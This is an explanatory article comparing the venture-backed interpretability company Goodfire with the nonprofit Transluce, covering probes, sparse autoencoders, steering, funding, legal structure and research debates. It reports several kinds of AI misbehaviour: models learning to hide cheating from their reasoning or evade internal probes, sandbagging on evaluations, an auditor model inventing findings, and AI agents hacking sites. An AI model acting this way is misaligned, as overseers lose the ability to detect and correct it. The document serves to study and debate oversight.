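# Nonprofit and venture-backed interpretability organizations and their competition for resources

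## What interpretability organizations do and how they are paid for

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a model's behavior by what happens inside it, not only by its inputs and outputs. A language model answers a question by passing long lists of numbers through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the model can print those numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them, and no programmer decided what each one should mean. Interpretability researchers build tools to work out what the numbers mean, and sometimes to change them.

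The largest AI companies employ teams to do interpretability research on their own models. Elsewhere, the work is done mainly by companies funded by venture capital, such as Goodfire, and nonprofits funded largely by donations, such as Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce were both founded in San Francisco in 2024, and they compete for many of the same people and computers.

### Reading and correcting a model

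In a comment under Transluce's founding letter, a user described using the lab's tool to investigate an error by Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta publishes its parameters, so outsiders can download it and study its internals. The user had asked it how many r's there are in "berry," and it answered zero. Transluce's tool shows which of the model's neurons (the small units that make up its layers) respond most strongly to a question, and groups them by topic. Some of the groups related to currency and Indian cities. Apparently the model was taking "rs" partly as "Rs," the abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons and asked again, Llama correctly answered two.

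The grouping works only if every neuron already has a label. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) supplied the labels for the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They trained a second model to describe each neuron, and its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

In the last step, which researchers call steering, they change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity while it runs. When steering fixes an answer, that is fair evidence that the suppressed neurons helped produce the mistake, but not that the fix is harmless. A model that no longer handles rupees well may do worse on the next question about prices in Mumbai.

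The rupee pattern is what the field calls a feature: a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something a person can name. Features do not always line up so neatly with neurons. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons folds unrelated concepts together, and the usual remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. If x is the activity at one point in the model (4,096 numbers, in Llama 3.1 8B), the autoencoder learns a much longer list of directions d₁, d₂, … dₙ and rewrites x as a weighted sum:

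x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training favors a close match while keeping nearly all the weights f at zero. A person or, often, another language model then reads the texts on which a given weight is high and proposes a name for the feature. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists feature 9,500 of roughly 32,000 in one dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B as "references to biblical texts and verses," a label written by GPT-4o-mini. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to x, or subtracts one, while the model runs.

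A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that detects one property in a model's internal activity. It multiplies the numbers that represent this activity by weights learned from labelled examples, adds them up, and reports whether the total passes a threshold. It cannot discover a property that nobody thought to look for, but it takes very little compute. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire staff described probes that add almost no delay, so a company can run them as safety filters while its model answers customers.

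Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery the field needs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data, he puts the share of easily interpreted neurons at 99 to 100%. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. The essay also covers language models, and a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons can be described concisely and their firing predicted. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) highlights the paper's finding that removing the weakest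 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error (its loss) by only 2.9%.

Other researchers are unpersuaded, at least about what follows. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Cammarata himself calls his view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it should matter for poorer labs, since training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of computing, and reading the neurons directly would avoid that expense. (Labelling them all would still cost something.)

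### Where the work happens

Interpretability teams inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can examine anything their employer has built. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the words carried more information about the activity. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method on it and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. The team has since moved away from its earlier aim of explaining networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,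 2026) describes a shift to work that should help safety within about 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved.

University groups study open-weight models too, and they train many of the people whom everyone else wants to hire.

**Goodfire**, the venture-backed company in this comparison, was founded by Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam. According to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), Ho had founded the recruiting startup RippleMatch, Balsam had been its founding engineer, and McGrath had started the DeepMind team that tries to work out models' computations in detail. Goodfire first planned to build a tool that let software developers inspect and edit the models they used. That became Ember, a product that let customers steer features. Goodfire removed features tied to harmful content before release and invited safety researchers to apply for access to the removed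 features.

Goodfire's stated mission has changed. In 2024 it was to advance "humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems." A later version, in Goodfire's *About Us*, adds designing superintelligent AI to understanding it, and today the company says its mission is to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI." Its newer work, which it calls intentional design, uses interpretability to shape a model during training. This is more ambitious than selling a debugging tool, and it brings Goodfire closer to the business of companies that make models.

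Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched the nonprofit **Transluce** in October 2024 to build "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest." They planned to release their tools as open source and try them in public on open-weight models before taking them to frontier developers and governments. Transluce's first results included descriptions of neurons. Its most widely used tool has been Docent, which searches the records of what AI agents did. When Transluce appealed for donations on the funding site Manifund, it said more than 25 organizations were using Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

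Much of Transluce's work is not interpretability in the strict sense. Docent, for example, reads transcripts, which are a model's output rather than its internals. Transluce's *Research* lists 29 reports, including ten under evaluations and five under investigations of incidents, such as AI agents targeting American and Canadian government websites. The lab's largest technical project is partly interpretability. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model on a large number of experiments with another model, until it can answer plain questions about that model, such as whether it has an objective it would not admit to. Any comparison of Goodfire and Transluce has to allow for these differences, although their work overlaps.

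### What each legal form allows

Transluce is a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity exempt under that section of the US tax code, and has no owners. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced in the database Siviq, lists no members or stockholders. Its board had three voting directors, two of them independent. The central IRS rule for such organizations is that none of their net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. Transluce may pay salaries, which its board set after comparing similar organizations, but it cannot give a founder or an employee a share in its future value.

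The tax rules also limit benefits to outsiders. An IRS technical guide distinguishes payouts to insiders from private benefit to other people who are not a proper object of charity. A nonprofit lab may therefore sell a service to an AI company, but it may not operate for that company's benefit.

Donors get no shares or dividends, but they can attach conditions to a gift or decline to give again. Declining may give them more influence over a lab that depends on donations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* limits the conditions donors can attach by ruling out money that would give a funder editorial control or close off a subject of research. It permits funding from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, if the lab discloses it, and it forbids the lab to hold equity in AI developers. The policy follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which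 Transluce set up, so the lab helped write the standard it now meets. The policy still gives outsiders specific commitments to hold the lab to.

Goodfire's owners include venture investors. Such investors buy shares expecting a large return when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange, and they commonly negotiate for a board seat and a say in any sale. A sale of Goodfire is plausible. OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

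Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, according to its investor Salesforce Ventures. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. The details vary by state, but most American companies with venture funding incorporate in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

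The duty is limited. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. They meet the duty to balance interests if their decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Only shareholders can sue over it, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or get an outside audit against a standard.

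The public benefit corporation statute also does not prevent a sale to a buyer with other priorities. It requires no special vote to drop the public purpose, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply. The law does let Goodfire's directors put the public purpose first. If they turned down a lucrative contract on safety grounds, they could defend the choice as part of their job, whereas directors of an ordinary company would have to explain how it served the stockholders in the long run. But the public has no legal means of making Goodfire's directors put that purpose first. Goodfire's filtering of harmful features in Ember, which the company has linked to its status as a public benefit corporation, was a voluntary choice.

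Delaware law bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, so a lab structured like Transluce could not simply merge into a company structured like Goodfire, even if both boards wanted to.

### What both are short of

Money is the obvious shortage, and the two organizations have very different amounts of it. It pays for compute, the processor time needed to run large models, train autoencoders and label millions of neurons. Transluce told donors that it wanted ten times as much. Money also helps with hiring, but only to a degree, because few people have done this research for long and the frontier developers want them too. Goodfire's staff includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Transluce says that it regularly competes with the top AI labs for recruits and wins.

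Interpretability labs cannot simply buy the access they need. Probes, autoencoders and steering all require a model's internal activity, which the developers of the leading closed models do not offer to ordinary customers. As testingthewaters remarks of Goodfire's neuron results, outsiders have no idea whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished architectures. One way around the problem is to work on fully open models. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples with the help of Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes its training data along with its models. Another way is to negotiate access with a developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement under which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI and review the company's tests for deception and similar behavior.

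It is disputed whether nonprofits building open tools can keep up with the companies under these conditions. If good tools come mostly from compute and experienced staff, the better-funded side should pull ahead, leaving the public with older tools than the developers and their suppliers use. But the nonprofits and companies may not be competing to do the same work. A company needs customers, and it is hard to see who would pay for a public report on agents misbehaving on government websites, or for a free description of every neuron in someone else's model. If so, a nonprofit lab could trail Goodfire in technique for years and still do work that would otherwise go undone.

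## The case for venture-backed interpretability

People who defend venture funding for interpretability start with how much work there is to do. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because biologists work with imperfect measurements, while a researcher who has a model's parameters can read every number inside it and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows. Ho also thinks neural networks contain orderly structure that researchers can find. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activity of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Yet Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full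 time, and he wanted "radically more investment, energy, and talent."

A government or a foundation could also supply that investment, so Ho's argument alone doesn't favor venture capital. The investors also predict demand for interpretability. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), the partner Deedy Das writes that AI models will be everywhere and that people will not be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives. Das, who took a seat on Goodfire's board, compares this to flying in a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaves. But most passengers know next to nothing about autopilots and fly anyway, because they trust the testing. Customers might likewise settle for a model that does well on tests and pay little for an explanation of it.

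Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument to other AI companies in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that especially value explanations of decisions, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic also bought shares in Goodfire, which was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures. But Amodei's argument mostly gives large developers a reason to expand their own interpretability teams, and an independent company needs buyers that have no such team.

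Goodfire has found customers. Co-founder Dan Balsam said on *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that its contracts start in the seven figures and that it works across life sciences, financial services and government. Its customers either have a model already or want to adapt an open one, and some want scientific discoveries more than they want to improve their model's behavior. Goodfire studied a model from the company Prima Mente that predicts Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, and found that the model relied on the length of the DNA fragments, which pointed to a new class of biomarkers. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's February 2026 announcement of its Series B funding round, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

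The founders also want customers for a scientific reason. Interpretability researchers have trouble telling a true explanation from a merely plausible one. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, writes in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that he is unenthusiastic about most proposed benchmarks, since they tend to measure proxies with no clear connection to anything that matters. He would rather ask whether the tools can make training produce the result somebody wanted. Customers supply such questions, and Balsam said on the podcast that a company sees whether its techniques work by going to market. This is a real but incomplete test. A bank can tell whether its chatbot invents fewer facts, but it can't tell, and may not care, whether Goodfire's account of the chatbot's inner workings is true.

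Profit is then supposed to pay for more basic research. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire describes itself as a research lab at its roots and says that foundational breakthroughs lead to more powerful tools. For now, investors presumably fund most of this research, and revenue is an imperfect guide to the science. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that much of Goodfire's work adapting customers' models still relies on traditional training techniques. He expects more of it to be done through intentional design over time.

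### Choosing what a model learns

Training a language model means showing it text, calculating how each parameter should change to make that text more likely, and then adjusting the parameters slightly in that direction. Engineers call the calculation backpropagation and its result the gradient. They can't see what the model is learning, so they train, test, adjust the data and train again. McGrath compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror. With intentional design, developers would inspect each update before making it and decide what the model should learn from the text.

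McGrath's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the features from a sparse autoencoder and gives each one a score:

sᵢ = average over the text of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

g is the gradient at one point in the model, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. A feature scores high if it is active in the text and the update would push along its direction. Because each feature already has a label in plain English, the scores amount to a list of what the model is about to learn. For the pirate text, the list included arithmetic and pirate talk, as well as incidental details of the example, such as encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So."

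No person could choose from the list for every text in a training run, so McGrath imagines a language model choosing, guided by written principles. A user's complaint about the pirate voice could then be turned directly into a change in training, without anyone assembling a new dataset.

Carrying out the choice is harder. The obvious method, subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the data still favors pirate talk and the model learns to produce it with other components. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop." Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid the problem, but the essay doesn't describe them.

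On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath illustrated the principle with inoculation prompting, a technique published by researchers elsewhere. It changes the instructions a model is given during training, which changes what the model learns from the gradient without blocking it. For example, a training task may have a loophole that lets a model cheat. If the instructions forbid cheating and the model cheats successfully anyway, it learns that ignoring instructions is rewarded. If the instructions say that cheating is fine for this task, the same success teaches it much less about how to behave in general.

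This work is at an early stage. McGrath writes that current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviors, and that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, which would gradually make a feature's label inaccurate.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's most detailed published example uses a simpler method than the pirate scheme. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to stop a model from making up facts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts toward whatever scores well. A program can easily score mathematics or code, but checking a long answer about legal history means looking up dozens of claims. The team wanted to know whether probes could score such answers instead.

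They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 questions meant to elicit long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to verify them. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's assessments from Gemma's internal activity alone. One probe locates claims, another estimates the chance that a claim is false, and two more evaluate retractions and corrections, respectively.

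When the probes flag a claim during training, Gemma receives a separate prompt and must keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Its reward is the relevant probe's score for the repair, multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic. The probe that sets the reward runs on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the text written by the model in training. The trained model therefore receives only a single number, with no direct information on how to change its internal activity to raise the probe's score.

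The best setup cut hallucinations by 58%. In that setup the model drafts 32 repairs for each flagged claim, the probes help select one, and the software inserts it into the answer before the model continues writing. The other setups did less well:

| Setup | Fewer hallucinations than the original model |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no probes running | 10% |
| Trained model, repairs kept outside the answer | 31% |
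| Original model, repairs inserted into the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, best of 32 repairs inserted into the answer | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 of the 58 points to the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer. Apparently a model makes fewer errors after its answer includes an admitted mistake. Another 13 points came from the repairs themselves and 10 from the model's improved first drafts. The Series B announcement credits "interpretability-informed training" with halving hallucinations, but this overstates the training's role, because the trained model without the probes would achieve only the 10% reduction. The result is better evidence for using probes in a running product than for using interpretability to change the model itself.

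The researchers tested other explanations for the drop in hallucinations. A model could hallucinate less by saying less, but without inserted repairs the trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With repairs inserted, it made 59.1. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed; the largest drop was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The team also asked Gemma to grade its own repairs in words. With 256 candidates to choose from, the probes beat Gemma's stated grades by nearly 15 percentage points, so its internal activity contained information about its mistakes that it could not put into an answer.

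Using the probes to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in computing, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A saving that large makes the method attractive to a company, and it would help a poorly funded lab even more.

The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42% of those. The same Gemini setup labeled the training data and graded the final results, although the team audited samples by hand. In rare cases, repeated repairs turned an answer into gibberish. The team also trained only one fairly small model on one behavior, for which the right answer could usually be found with a web search.

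### Whether a model learns to hide

Many safety researchers worried more about the method than the numbers. A probe is useful for oversight because nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become honest, or it may keep deceiving in a way the probe misses, leaving the developer without a means of detecting it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" and told developers to train only on a model's final output, never on the results of the tools they use to see how the model reached it.

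Some evidence supports the worry. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled an OpenAI experiment that penalized a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning. Cheating fell at first but later came back, and the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. Labenz also cited work showing that models can learn to evade detectors that read their internal activity.

The argument began on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, days after Goodfire published its plans. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson (2026) asked whether the company was properly managing the risk of training on interpretability, and whether choosing among the parts of a gradient was different enough to avoid it. A user called khafra compared the plan to a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another user, JBlack, argued that choosing would help only if researchers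 could correctly interpret every part, and that because they can't, the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agreed with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version for language models. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without ruining itself. People feel distress when they merely believe a friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to the contents of their beliefs. He thinks this works because the reward changes what people want, while a separate process keeps their beliefs accurate. Language models lack this division. Byrnes later added that even if the reward never directly teaches a system to evade the detector, a system that happens on an undetected form of deception will get rewarded for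 it and do it more. This caveat also applies to Goodfire's design.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research into this technique, though not its immediate use. It argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and that nobody has shown internal activity to be a worse proxy than the others. Using internal activity may also make some goals much easier to specify, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. The researcher was more concerned about developers who retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model could end up with no readable representation at all. The researcher also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to be worth reserving for a final test of models, having seen no trustworthy lie detector.

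Commenters on the essay thought it was too optimistic about how developers would behave. One argued that the burden of proof is backwards in practice, because companies use a technique that seems to fix a problem until somebody demonstrates that it hides the problem instead. The author expected frontier developers to hold off anyway, since changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble. Another commenter replied that the change would take them a few days at most.

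Goodfire accepts much of this. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that running backpropagation through a probe is an "extremely bad idea," because the model can easily shift its internal activity to where the probe doesn't detect it. Goodfire relies on the frozen copy to prevent that. To fool a probe on a frozen copy, the model has to find wording that misleads it, guided only by a score, and McGrath thinks learning to stop hallucinating was easier. He also proposes that developers train with tools that need little compute, such as autoencoders, and keep slower, more thorough ones for testing the finished model. He admits that if all the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent things, a model that evades one may evade the others.

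The hallucination experiment was a partial test. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes identified good repairs about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen one. McGrath said that in longer runs the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe, so the team stopped there. If the model had fooled the probe, Gemini's web searches would also have revealed it. A few days later, FAR AI, another safety research group, published a broader study in which, according to McGrath and Balsam, some setups did produce models that hid their behavior. They said that backpropagating through the probe failed immediately, and that an inaccurate probe gave the model less reason to change its behavior.

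So the frozen-copy design has held up in a fair test on hallucination. It is unclear how well that result carries over to deception, the case critics care about most. A researcher can check an invented date against the web but cannot look up a model's intentions, so a probe for deception could fail without anyone noticing. Balsam said he would not recommend using the techniques today to make a model less deceptive, and that Goodfire was sticking to problems with low stakes and careful measurements. McGrath advised against using them in frontier training runs for now. He would first want to see auditors find planted problems in the resulting models at least as well as before. Balsam also gave a commercial reason for caution. Goodfire sells probes as safety filters, so making models unreadable would ruin its own product.

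### What investors need back

That incentive is real, but Goodfire's investors are counting on a very large return, and the critics asked who would provide it. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, themanxloiner asked whether the Series B was a big deal. One commenter predicted that it would make interpretability harder overall, because Goodfire would train models against the field's own measurements. The commenter saw no way for Goodfire to make enough profit except by helping frontier developers train their models. Goodfire's announcements had encouraged this idea. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers."

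McGrath replied in the thread that, in purely commercial terms, frontier developers are "terrible customers" because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and the work is so close to their own expertise that they would soon cut out the supplier. The DeepMind researcher independently guessed that no lab would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the methods, probably well under $25 million, and suggested companies that adapt open models as a better market. Those are roughly the customers Balsam describes.

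However, McGrath would not promise to turn frontier developers away. He wrote that Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and that a good alignment technique is worthless unless someone uses it where it matters. His critic replied that an acquisition was the more likely path, and that it would remove most of the obstacles on McGrath's list. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire a few months later support that reply. An acquisition could give investors their return without Goodfire ever building a large business, and the buyer would decide what became of the research.

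The need for a return can also displace research well before any sale. Staff spend their time on customers' problems, and sharing methods can weaken the company's advantage over competitors. On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that Goodfire was withholding some results on intentional design, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case the techniques proved dangerous. He admitted to being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist." Caution about dangerous results is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell why a particular result was withheld. The critic on themanxloiner's thread doubted that Goodfire was the right organization to look for evidence against its own methods, partly because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath replied that these were no longer in its default paperwork.

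Goodfire responds that its products come from basic research, so neglecting it would soon leave the company with little to sell. This is plausible for research that leads to a better probe or a cheaper training method, but less so for a finding that would benefit only the public or show intentional design to be unsafe. Balsam said that if Goodfire ever solved alignment, it would share the solution for humanity's benefit instead of keeping it for profit. If the techniques turned out to be dangerous, he said, the company would "make the appropriate decisions from there," which would leave the judgment to Goodfire's directors.

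## The case for nonprofit labs, as competitors or as suppliers of what the market leaves out

Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, wanted safety decisions made in the open. They wrote in its founding letter that companies building AI systems "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety," and that the public should be able to vet the tools for inspecting models.

Their case for doing this in a nonprofit mixes two independent claims. The first is that a small lab can keep up with much richer companies if it trains AI systems to study other AI systems, because its understanding then grows with computing power as well as staff size. The second is that the lab doesn't have to keep up, because it makes things that no customer will pay for.

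### Using AI to study AI

In the founding letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann compare a researcher studying a model to an explorer in a vast cavern, and they want to send in teams of AI agents to map it. They appeal to the "bitter lesson," a maxim in AI research that simple methods using a lot of compute and data eventually beat methods that experts design by hand.

In its appeal on Manifund, Transluce applies this to oversight. AI systems generate far more data than people can read, including transcripts, responses to millions of prompts and the activity of every neuron. The data is, however, good training material for another model. Transluce says the resulting tools would be "superhuman" only at helping people oversee AI, for instance by catching strange behavior before a model is released.

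The most ambitious version is the oversight model that Steinhardt proposed in July 2026. One of his examples is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A short program checks for this by having a language model write 20 tasks of one kind, such as moderately hard coding problems. It gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a line at the top announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model grades the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program then records the kind of task and whether the average grade was more than 1.5 points lower with the announcement.

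Transluce would run many such programs, some of which would also retrain the model under study or alter its internal activity. It would then train the oversight model to predict some of the recorded results from the others. A researcher looking for sandbagging could tell the oversight model that the gap is above 1.5 points, ask what kind of task would produce a gap that large, and run the program to check the answer.

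The method is attractive because nobody has to label anything. Every result comes from a program that ran, so Steinhardt writes that the training data can never be "wrong," and the lab can make more of it by writing more programs and buying more compute. He is right about what the programs output, but it is less clear that they measure what the researcher wants to know. For example, a model might write shorter or more cautious replies after reading the words "safety evaluation" and get lower grades without hiding any ability.

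Anthropic has produced some evidence for the general idea. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. Under the first scoring schemes, Haiku learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with no planted behaviors. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

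A small model that can do a large model's work helps a lab with little money. But a frontier developer ran this experiment, and the bitter lesson favors labs with more compute. If understanding grows with compute, the developers should end up understanding the most. Transluce could still lead if the developers spend very little of their compute on oversight, but they could choose to spend more.

The costs are already substantial. METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so METR's small team used AI to read them. This took roughly $400,000 in computing credits, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher usage limits, which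 rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The nonprofit could do this work only with an AI developer's cooperation, and it still had doubts about whether its AI was telling the truth.

### What customers will not buy

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and its maker can't easily keep people from using it. Street lighting is a common example. Software meets the first condition, since another copy costs almost nothing, but it meets the second only if its maker releases it, because a company can put a tool behind a password. A published finding comes closer to meeting both. Once Transluce reports that AI agents have targeted government websites, anyone can act on the report, including people who would never have paid for it.

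Suppose an interpretability tool costs $5 million to build (all numbers here are invented). Fifty users, such as university groups, small charities and government offices, would each get $200,000 of value from it but could pay only $30,000. One AI developer would pay $6 million, but only if nobody else could use it.

| | Sold to one developer | Sold to the 50 users | Released free |
|---|---|---|---|
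| Revenue | $6 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Cost | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit or loss | $1 million | −$3.5 million | −$5 million |
| Value to those who use it | at least $6 million | $10 million | $10 million |

A company builds the exclusive version and makes $1 million, because it would lose $3.5 million by serving the fifty users. A nonprofit lab with $5 million in donations can build the open version, which gives those users $10 million of value. Other people can also inspect the tool and find its mistakes, a benefit not included in the table. The lab could instead charge users what they can afford and ask donors for the other $3.5 million, but then it would have to exclude anyone who didn't pay.

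The company's choice depends on what its customers can pay. If each of the fifty could pay more than $120,000, it would earn more from them than from the developer. It would also sell to everyone if the developer cared little about exclusivity and would pay, say, $5 million without it, because total revenue would then be $6.5 million.

The $200,000 value per user is the weakest number in the example, because a free download shows very little about how much someone values a tool. A sale would show that the buyer valued it at its price or more. If the true value were $80,000, the fifty users would get $4 million of value from a tool that cost $5 million, and neither the lab nor its donors could easily find out.

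An exclusive buyer is plausible, since OpenAI explored buying all of Goodfire, as The Information reported. Some of Transluce's work is even less likely to sell than the tool in the example. In October 2026, a volunteer on Transluce's incident blog described what looked like AI agents searching historical newspapers in five archives. Nobody knew which model it was or who was running it, so Transluce had no one to charge. Transluce also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which in September published an open letter asking all frontier developers to let independent evaluators work inside them. More than 200 people signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

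Steinhardt is more specific about what the market leaves out. According to *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026), most customers want to check for toxic language, hallucinations and breaches of regulations. Demand for harder checks, such as whether an agent shows deceptive patterns or subtly poor judgment over a long task, is growing but "still emerging." Goodfire's record fits this description. Its most detailed published experiment was on hallucinations, and it has stayed away from studying deception, although Balsam gave safety as a reason for that.

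Public rankings are another product with few natural buyers. Steinhardt points out that fuel economy became a selling point for carmakers once the US government standardized the ratings, and he thinks public scores for sycophancy or deception could put similar pressure on AI developers. To work, the scores have to be public and comparable, and a developer has little reason to pay for a ranking in which its own model might come last.

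However, Steinhardt expects part of this gap to close. He compares hard oversight work to early investment in solar power, and to the subsidized depots that sold safe milk before there was much of a market for it. In both cases costs fell as production grew, and commercial investment followed. He says that evaluations are still expensive, with METR often spending months of staff time on a single set of tests, but that Docent has become cheaper and better as more people have used it. If the comparison holds, donors will fund the work for some years, and then companies like Goodfire could take over much of it. The comparison doesn't hold for the newspaper searches, which will probably never have a paying customer.

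### Who should do the checking

Transluce told donors that society can't rely on AI developers to "grade their own homework." Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made the same argument in January 2026 when he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier models.

A developer that tests its own models has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, because it chooses which tests to run, when to stop looking and whether a worrying result is serious enough to delay a release. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt writes that safety work inside a developer is subject to its leaders' priorities, which commercial pressure and the race with other developers ultimately dictate. Developers do investigate their own models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested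 heavily in finding out why the company's models misbehaved and in explaining the causes publicly. The team probably knows more about those models than any outsider could, but readers can't check what it left out.

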